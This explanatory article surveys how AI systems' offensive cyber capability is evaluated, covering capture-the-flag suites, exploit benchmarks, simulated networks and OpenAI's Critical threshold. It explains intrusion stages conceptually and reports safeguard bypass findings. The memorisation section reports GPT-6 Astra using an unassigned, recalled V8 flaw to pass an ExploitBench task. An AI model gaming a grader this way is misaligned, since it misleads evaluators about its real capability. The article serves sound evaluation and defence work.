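# Evaluating AI systems' offensive cyber capability against realistic networks and shared software

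## What does it mean to measure an AI system's offensive cyber capability?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain unauthorized access or control. To measure it in an AI system, evaluators give the system a target, a goal and some tools, then record how far it gets. AI developers do this before releasing their models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a few private testing firms. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

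AISI has tracked this capability since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, while the Anthropic model AISI had just tested could carry out a multi-stage attack on a vulnerable network that would take human professionals days. Methods of measurement have lagged behind. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (US National Academies, 2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend. Each evaluator builds its own tests, so a score means little without knowing the target and the resources the system was given.

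### One intrusion from start to finish

Imagine a wholesaler that sells supplies to dental clinics and keeps their bank details on a server in its accounts department. An intruder wants those details. The program that runs the wholesaler's ordering website mistakenly answers some requests it should refuse. A mistake like this, in software or in how someone has set it up, is a vulnerability. The intruder has a short piece of code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. If the people who maintain the software don't know about the vulnerability, no fix exists, and it is called a zero-day. If they published a fix last month and the wholesaler hasn't installed it, the intruder can still get in, but the wholesaler could have prevented it.

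The exploit gives the intruder control of the machine that runs the website. This first point of access is called a foothold, and it is of little use so far because the website's account can read orders and almost nothing else. But an administrator once made a setting too permissive, and the intruder uses it to turn the limited account into one with full rights over the machine, a step called privilege escalation. The intruder can now read a file containing a password for the backup system, which connects to the accounts server. Moving from machine to machine inside a network in this way is called lateral movement, and here it ends with the intruder getting a copy of the bank details.

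None of the weaknesses in the story looks serious on its own. A busy technician might well have put the loose setting at the bottom of the repair list, since no outsider could reach the machine it was on. The damage comes from chaining, which means combining several exploits or steps so that each makes the next possible. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, expects attackers to use AI for chaining. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it lists combining less severe vulnerabilities into more potent ones among the tasks that models can take over.

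Chaining steps into a full attack complicates measurement, because a system may complete every step as a separate exercise and still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that when models stalled partway through its simulated attacks, it could not tell whether they lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

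### What evaluators put to the test

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run a program or connect to a server. To do that it needs a harness, which is software that carries out the model's commands, feeds back the results, keeps a record of what it has tried and lets it repeat the process. The model and harness together make an AI agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model against real software using its standard coding harness, Codex, and gave the agent web access, common research tools such as debuggers, and up to 64 subagents to divide the work.

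Evaluators also fix a token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so capping them limits the computing and money spent. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for a simulated network. At list prices, one 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. Every result therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget, although headlines usually mention only the model.

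The versions that evaluators test often differ from the ones the public can use. Public versions decline many requests for help with attacks, and filters outside the model block others. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance. An evaluator who used the public version would mostly record refusals, which don't show whether the model could have done the work. Evaluators therefore often test with safeguards disabled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, run at its highest settings in the best harness available. The aim is to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model.

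Testing this way makes sense because safeguards do not always hold. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models altogether, because anyone can download and modify their parameters.

Even testing a model without its safeguards may miss some of its ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because a better harness may appear later. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a benchmark overstates performance if the model's training data included the test material.

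### From puzzles to live systems

The simplest thing to measure is whether an agent can complete a single task. The most familiar kind is the capture-the-flag task, in which the builders hide a string of characters behind a vulnerability in a program and the agent succeeds if it recovers the string. AISI has a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 are within reach of someone with a technical background and little security knowledge, while the hardest 8 require ten or more years of experience. Such tasks are easy to repeat and mark, but a solution always exists, which real attackers can't count on. In the wholesaler's case, a single task would cover only the hole in the website.

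A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether an agent can carry out a multi-step attack. Its builders connect several machines, plant routes between them and count how many steps the agent completes. Ranges often lack active defenders, and AISI's have had none so far. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that assessments now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because models have become too capable for the simpler settings. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more to build and that the result depends on how good the defenders are.

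Real software has no planted route. In FrontierCyber, a suite run by the private testing firm Irregular, the agent receives current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that the testers can verify. If the agent fails, it may have missed a vulnerability, or there may have been none within reach, so failures are harder to interpret than on a puzzle. An agent that breaks real software may have found a zero-day, which the evaluator then has to report to the maintainers and keep quiet about in the meantime. For this reason, Irregular describes its findings only in general terms in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so outsiders cannot check the details.

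Testing a copy of a program in a laboratory still leaves out the company around it, including its staff and forgotten settings. AISI came closer to those conditions by spending two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, a near-copy that engineers use to try out changes. It fixed several real problems. Financial supervisors go further and have human teams attack banks' running systems in threat-led penetration tests.

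### When many organisations run the same software

If the wholesaler's own programmer wrote the ordering website, the vulnerability exposes one firm. If the wholesaler bought the software from a supplier with thousands of customers, the same exploit may work against all of them, and an intruder who has developed it can reuse it with little extra effort. A benchmark would count either discovery as one solved challenge. Irregular reports that Astra found a vulnerability of the second kind in a widely deployed open-source database system, and that the testers reproduced it across several release lines, including the latest.

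A flaw in shared software exposes every organisation that uses it, and each one has to test and install the fix once the maintainers publish it. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. The ESRB expects AI to shrink the time available for testing and installing fixes from weeks to hours. It also notes that banks must follow procedures for testing changes before they make them, and that some open-source projects lack the people to keep up with the rate at which flaws are discovered. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries and beyond, has accordingly asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through technology they share. A test on a single company's network, however realistic, does not measure exposure to that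 kind of disruption.

### Capability and risk

Tests of the kinds above measure capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions. Risk concerns how likely harm is and how bad it would be. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) separates the two using the three ordinary components of risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and working out its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard. The score then supplies part of the frequency estimate, since an attack that no system can perform will not occur. The score does not show whether real attackers would find the method practical or how much damage would follow.

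The wholesaler can lower its risk even if the AI systems that might attack it don't change. It can install the fix for its website promptly, or employ someone to notice when the backup system connects to the accounts server at three in the morning. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury also distinguished capability from risk in a joint statement in May 2026. They judged that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, but they linked the threat facing firms to malicious use of those models, and singled out firms that have underinvested in basic security.

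Risk can also rise while every score stays the same. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. A capability that a developer now keeps behind access controls may therefore be available within months to people who face no controls. A low success rate does not rule out a serious threat either. The National Academies note that defenders must protect everything all the time, while attackers need to succeed only once. Three successes in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker who can retry for the price of the tokens without setting off an alarm.

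### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Some developers have written down in advance which capabilities would oblige them to act. OpenAI's framework lists capability, associated risk and safeguards separately. It focuses on severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.

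Either of two conditions is enough for Critical:

- The model, equipped with tools, can find vulnerabilities and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervening.
- The model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a high-level goal.

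A hardened system is one whose owners or makers have deliberately made it difficult to break into, by closing off what it does not need and adding protections that stop a single mistake from giving an intruder control. Success on an undefended range therefore cannot meet either condition. The targets must be "real-world" systems rather than ones built for practice, and a single lucky find is not enough to satisfy "many". If an expert steers the agent away from a dead end during the test, the result does not count, because the agent must succeed without human intervention.

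GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It relied on automated benchmarks and on long trials in which its own experts supervised the agent for safety and checked its results but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections and asked the agent to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI reported that Astra also succeeded against the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration within 12 hours.

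If the experts had not looked closely at the browser build, they could have reported a success against a "hardened" target that had weaker protections than the real one. Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its own browser case, the test configuration had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. The two sets of findings need not conflict, since the targets and test conditions differed. But OpenAI has withheld product names and detailed configurations while fixes are pending, so readers cannot compare what each evaluator meant by "hardened". OpenAI's published trials give good support for the claim that Astra can work against hardened software without guidance. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether two named types of target, together with benchmark results and Irregular's discoveries, amount to "many"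 critical systems.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the designation. The company had decided that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

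## How is the discovery and exploitation of single flaws tested?

Breaking into a program involves finding a vulnerability, proving it is real by making the program misbehave, and turning that misbehaviour into control. Evaluators set tasks on each of these steps, and the tasks differ mainly in how much of the work the evaluators do for the agent before it starts. An agent may begin a capture-the-flag task knowing little more than that a solution exists, while an agent asked to build an exploit may begin with a description of the flaw and the published fix.

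### Capture-the-flag tasks

The agent receives a target, such as a small web service or a compiled program, and has to recover a hidden string, called a flag. A marking program then only has to compare the agent's answer with the correct string.

By July 2026 AISI's full suite had 96 short tasks, 70 of which it uses for comparisons over time. The tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's levels between beginner and expert contain 25 tasks that call for one to three years of security experience and 19 that call for three to ten.

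No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI averaged the results of five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each, 20 times its limit for easier tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level attempts, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's scores in the two evaluations, so I would not read much into their ranking. Their lead over GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to noise.

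Irregular's Atomic Challenges are also short, well-defined tasks, 22 in all. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, and 52% in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, so both unsolved challenges were in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51% in the same categories. Astra therefore improved in the two categories where Sol already scored high and hardly at all in evasion, though with so few challenges, one or two hard ones could account for much of that pattern.

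### Reproducing a known vulnerability

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on mistakes that programmers really made, rather than flaws written on purpose for a puzzle. It uses 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and records which ones cause problems.

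For each task, the agent receives the source code as it stood before the fix, a working copy of the program and a short description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long, and the median codebase has about 387,000 lines. The agent must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. It can try an input, see what happens and revise it.

Wang and colleagues check the result by running the input on two versions of the program, one from before the flaw was fixed and one from after. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are extra checks that halt the program when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it should not touch. The input must crash only the earlier version. If both crash, the agent gets no credit, because it has probably hit some other flaw.

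The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the target flaws when given only the code, and about 9% when also given a description of the flaw. At the easiest level, the agent is also shown where the program crashed and how the maintainers fixed the flaw, much like an attacker who studies a new fix before other organisations have installed it.

Newer models have surpassed the scores in the original paper. In 2025 the best full run, with Claude Sonnet 4, reached 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was reproducing 83% of the 1,507 flaws with one attempt at each, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 67% and Opus 4.5 reproduced 51%.

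CyberGym covers only flaws that sanitizers can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. The wholesaler's website answered requests it should have refused, a flaw that would not have caused a crash or triggered a sanitizer report.

### Building an exploit for a given vulnerability

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants to make the program do something specific. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets from causing a crash to achieving that control, using 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 has several layers of protection, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in the deployed version, even if the flaw is already public.

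The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw, the fix, ready-built copies of the engine and the usual debugging tools, but no example that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on money or time would penalise models with expensive or slow providers.

They award credit for 16 separate capabilities, which they group into five tiers. From the bottom up, the agent has to:

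- run the part of the program that the fix changed;
- trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable and repaired versions behave differently;
- gain limited control of memory inside V8's own sandbox, an inner barrier meant to contain damage;
- read or change memory beyond that barrier;
- redirect the program and make it carry out the attacker's instructions, known as arbitrary code execution.

For the upper tiers, the grading program creates a fresh random value or location and checks whether the submitted code can read, change or reach it. It runs this check three times with different values and gives credit only if all three attempts succeed, so no second model has to judge whether an exploit is convincing. Agents submitted 429 pieces of code that used a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it because the correct address changed each time.

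In May 2026 Lee and Brumley reported results for nine models, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw. All nine reached the relevant code on nearly every flaw. The eight models that were then publicly available mostly stopped at a crash or inside the sandbox, and none achieved code execution in the main test. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic also describes the step out of the sandbox as a sharp divide between models. It ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results.

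The usual headline score is a percentage of capabilities, so it is easy to misread. For each flaw, an agent gets full marks if it achieves code execution, and otherwise gets the share of the 16 capabilities it has demonstrated. An agent that triggered every flaw but got no further could score up to 31% (five of 16 capabilities) without finishing an exploit.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored close to that figure. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so on 20 on average. Those models had an average score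 of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The evaluators tested the US models with system-level safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The agencies based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, so they gave that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models.

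Other exploit benchmarks give no partial credit. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in the version OpenAI uses, covering V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to recover a flag by running its own code on the target. A second AI agent then checks that the first used the intended vulnerability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 70% on ExploitBench and 22% on ExploitGym. The two benchmarks have different targets, but part of the gap must come from the difference in scoring.

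CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An attack succeeds if it achieves a concrete effect, such as extracting a database. When the benchmark was new, agents could exploit at most 13% of the flaws. OpenAI has since stopped using it because it is too easy.

### Finding a flaw nobody has pointed out

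Evaluators can test discovery by using known flaws and withholding the answers from the agent. SEC-bench Pro does this with 183 confirmed vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox. A grading program runs the agent's input on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and the latest one to check whether it triggers the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it added another agent that reviews the attempt and checks whether repairing the suspected files makes the input harmless. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by testing whether agents can discover a flaw, prove it exists and write the fix, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

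The alternative is to have agents search current software for flaws. Wang and colleagues did this with 431 open-source projects, giving the agents only the code. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct zero-days by hand. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which yielded seven zero-days. A sanitizer can report a crash automatically, but someone still has to work out whether several crashes share a cause and whether the maintainers already know about the flaw. Because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained, the researchers could count the flaws found but not calculate a success rate. Irregular's FrontierCyber similarly tests agents on current commercial products.

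OpenAI's Sandbox Bench makes this kind of search easier to score by requiring the agent to recover a protected flag. It has 22 challenges built around software of the kind OpenAI runs internally. The agent gets the source code, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them do not always rise together, so a test of one does not reliably measure the other. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models in June 2026 and concluded, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, that the jump in exploit development was real and large. It could not tell how much discovery had improved, because spending on the search had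 surged as reported vulnerabilities rose.

### Saturation and memorisation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, is saturated. Both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview got perfect scores, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the most capable models. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag suite and CVE-Bench. ExploitBench became saturated within months. In May the best model exploited 18 of 41 flaws, and by September Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

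OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt achieved code execution. A model that failed four of its five attempts at every flaw would also score 100%, so Astra's score does not mean that it succeeds every time.

The more serious doubt is about memorisation. ExploitBench's flaws are public, and published exploits and explanations for some of them may have been in a model's training data. Lee and Brumley acknowledged this but argued that their grading did not reward memorisation, because an exploit copied with fixed addresses would fail when the addresses changed. OpenAI then found a case where this defence failed. On one task, Astra could not build an exploit from the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known vulnerability in that old version of V8 and used it to achieve code execution. The grading program checks what the agent's code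 can do to the engine, not which flaw it used, so changing the addresses did not prevent this. ExploitGym's second agent is meant to reject such shortcuts.

OpenAI responded by building a second test, *ExploitBench (June–August 2026)*, from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The agent has to achieve code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. OpenAI also adopted SRE-Bench, whose 262 reverse-engineering tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, so that a model should not have met them in training. The launch announcement gives these scores for OpenAI's two models:

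| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known V8 flaws, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what private programs do, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws, with no partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

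The second ExploitBench test rules out the simplest explanation for Astra's perfect score, which is that it had learned published exploits in training. The 20 flaws in this test became public too late for that, and Astra still exploited a good part of them. OpenAI reported that Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test, about which nothing had been published, and used them in its exploits.

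The test cannot rule out that Astra relied on general methods it had learned from older V8 exploits. Lee and Brumley saw models do this, and they compare it to the way a human specialist works. The source of the methods hardly matters to an attacker, but it matters for predicting how Astra would do on other software, because all 20 flaws are in V8, which is unusually well studied. Astra might do worse on software that people have published less about, which the test doesn't measure.

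The drop from 100% to 39.0% also doesn't measure how much memorisation inflated the first score. OpenAI describes the second test in terms of code execution alone and includes full Chrome releases among the targets. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so 100% may be impossible for any model. And 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, which suggests that OpenAI averaged over several attempts or targets, a stricter measure than the best of five.

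OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The higher score would reduce Astra's advantage over Sol from about seven times to a little over three. That ratio is still rough because, with only 20 flaws, the result on a single flaw can change a score by up to five points.

CyberGym had earlier used a check on memorisation that took less work. It compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after the model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1, for example, reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but the second figure rests on only eight successes, too few to exclude a real effect. The newest flaw in the collection dates from April 2025, so the comparison can't be made for models trained on later data. OpenAI's second test will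 have the same limitation once developers train models on text from after August 2026.

### What single tasks leave out

Even a perfect score on fresh flaws would show only part of what an intrusion requires. Lee and Brumley do not test the steps that turn an exploit into something an attacker could use, which include getting past security software and keeping access afterwards. They also test on one known version of V8, whereas an attacker may not know which version the target runs. In most of these benchmarks, the evaluator chooses the program and often the flaw, so the agent never has to decide what is worth attacking or when to give up and look elsewhere.

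Single tasks also leave out weaknesses like the wholesaler's careless setting and stored password, which mattered only once the intruder was inside. AISI notes that a real attack may chain dozens of steps across several machines.

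## How are chained attacks tested in simulated networks?

Evaluators use simulated networks, or cyber ranges, to test whether an AI agent can carry an attack from one machine to the next. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, but these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and hardly represented a defender's monitoring (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI therefore began to design its own networks, with a mix of operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

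### How a range test runs

In most ranges, the builders plant a series of weaknesses that leads from the agent's starting point to its goal. The agent works alone until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens or time.

The Last Ones, a range built by AISI, simulates a corporate network. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, puts its size at four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. A similar test based on the wholesaler would start with the agent in control of the machine that runs the website and end when it had copied the bank details. It wouldn't test whether the agent could break into the website.

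AISI used a fairly simple harness, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data. The model alternated between reasoning about what to do and running a command. It had the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some extra ones. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the harness periodically summarized the older parts of the record. This lets the run continue, but if a summary omits a password the agent found hours earlier, the agent may have to search for it again.

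The builders of a simulated network know the planted attack route, so they can divide it into steps and give partial credit. The route in The Last Ones has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Evaluators usually publish the average number of steps an agent completes and the number of runs in which it reaches the goal.

The average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs can give very different impressions. An average of 16 steps might mean that every run stopped at the same obstacle halfway along, or that half the runs reached the database and the other half went nowhere. The wholesaler would lose its bank details only in the second case, although an intruder who gets halfway may still have passwords to sell. The average is more useful for tracking progress while no model can finish. Once some models can, the number of complete runs is a better measure of the damage they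 could do.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps in order and stops at its first failure. It has the same chance, p, of completing each step it attempts, regardless of its earlier successes. Its chance of completing the whole chain is then p³², and it completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
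|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% nearly triples the completion rate for the whole chain and raises the average number of steps completed by about half. A test of single tasks could easily miss such a small improvement. This is one reason a range can seem far too hard for every model and then be too easy a few months later.

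Real attack steps depend on one another, so evaluators can't calculate a completion rate from scores on single tasks. An agent that fails a step can usually try again. With a 50% chance of success on each attempt and up to five attempts, it will succeed about 97% of the time, but every attempt uses tokens that it may need later. Everything that follows also depends on what the agent finds early on. In the wholesaler's network, an agent that overlooked the file with the backup password would be stuck, however good it was at the remaining steps.

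Dependence between steps can raise or lower the completion rate. On a 32-step chain, an agent might complete every step in half of its runs, perhaps because it started with a good plan, and have a 90% chance at each step in the other half. Its average chance per step would be 95%, but it would finish about 52% of its runs, compared with 19% if the steps were independent. Another agent might always complete 31 of the steps and always fail the other one, which requires a skill it lacks. It would average about 97% per step but never finish. Evaluators can only tell such agents apart by running the whole chain.

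### Seven models on two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports AISI's results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI tested the models on The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Such systems run physical equipment, for instance in factories and power stations.

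On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack chain, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. No model finished the chain at any budget, and the best single run reached 22 steps.

Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about six for the part the agent completed in that best run. Counting steps therefore overstated the agent's progress, because it had completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in expert time. By these estimates, an expert would need an average of 48 minutes for each of the ten remaining steps, compared with 16 minutes for each step the agent completed.

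The estimates of human time are rough. NIST gives about 20 hours for the same 32-step attack, over 40% more than the figure in AISI's paper. The estimates are more useful for comparing parts of the chain than for predicting how long a person would take.

Cooling Tower was harder for the models, although it has far fewer steps. The most recent models were the first to complete any of its seven steps reliably, and they averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps. No run got past the third step.

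Folkerts and colleagues also varied the token budget. Scores rose log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker would need little money and no technical skill to get this improvement. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

Because improvement is log-linear, buying enough tokens to get an early-2026 model to the end of the chain becomes expensive. If the 59% gain applied to Opus 4.6, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to about 15.6 at 100 million tokens. Another tenfold increase, to a billion, would bring it to about 21. If the trend continued, the model would need more than 60 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost over $50,000 per attempt at the same price. A lucky run could finish with far fewer tokens.

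### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports early results in which Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten.

AISI then gained access to a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5's count on The Last Ones was now three of ten.

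If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing three runs in ten would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing six in ten about 98.4%. The newer checkpoint would have needed to cut its failure rate per step by a little more than half. Ten runs are too few to show that the true completion rate doubled, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests a real improvement. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. An evaluator who tests one checkpoint shortly before release may underestimate the version that customers receive.

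The same arithmetic shows why step counts on different ranges aren't comparable. Completing Cooling Tower's seven-step chain in three out of ten runs corresponds to a success rate of about 84% per step, much lower than the 96.3% for The Last Ones. The steps in Cooling Tower were harder for the model, or the builders had divided the attack into bigger steps.

The newer models also made better use of large token budgets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. Additional tokens helped a model that could sustain a long attack more than one that would soon get stuck.

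Both ranges represented small networks with no active defences, and the agent started with initial access. AISI acknowledged that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems. It also had too few ranges to estimate time horizons from them, so it used its short tasks instead. It was working on harder ranges with defences.

### A network without a planted route

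AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route to the goal, because it wanted to know whether a model could find a way through a network that had undergone threat modelling and a security design review (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Threat modelling means working out in advance how attackers might get in, so that the designers can close off those routes.

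The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review the range's security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

The company's Windows network has separately administered parts for corporate use, systems management and research. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation. Machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and endpoint protection software watches each machine for malicious activity. The agent starts without login details, on a separate machine that can connect to the network. AISI tells it only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

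A range like this is harder to score than The Last Ones. The builders have no known route to divide into steps, so they can't easily tell an agent that is halfway through from one that is making no progress. They also can't be sure that a route exists. If every model had failed, the network might have been secure, or the models might have missed a route. A success is easier to interpret because it proves the network had a route the builders didn't intend.

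AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both Astra models had succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
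| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so the success rate doesn't show which is better. However, GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens.

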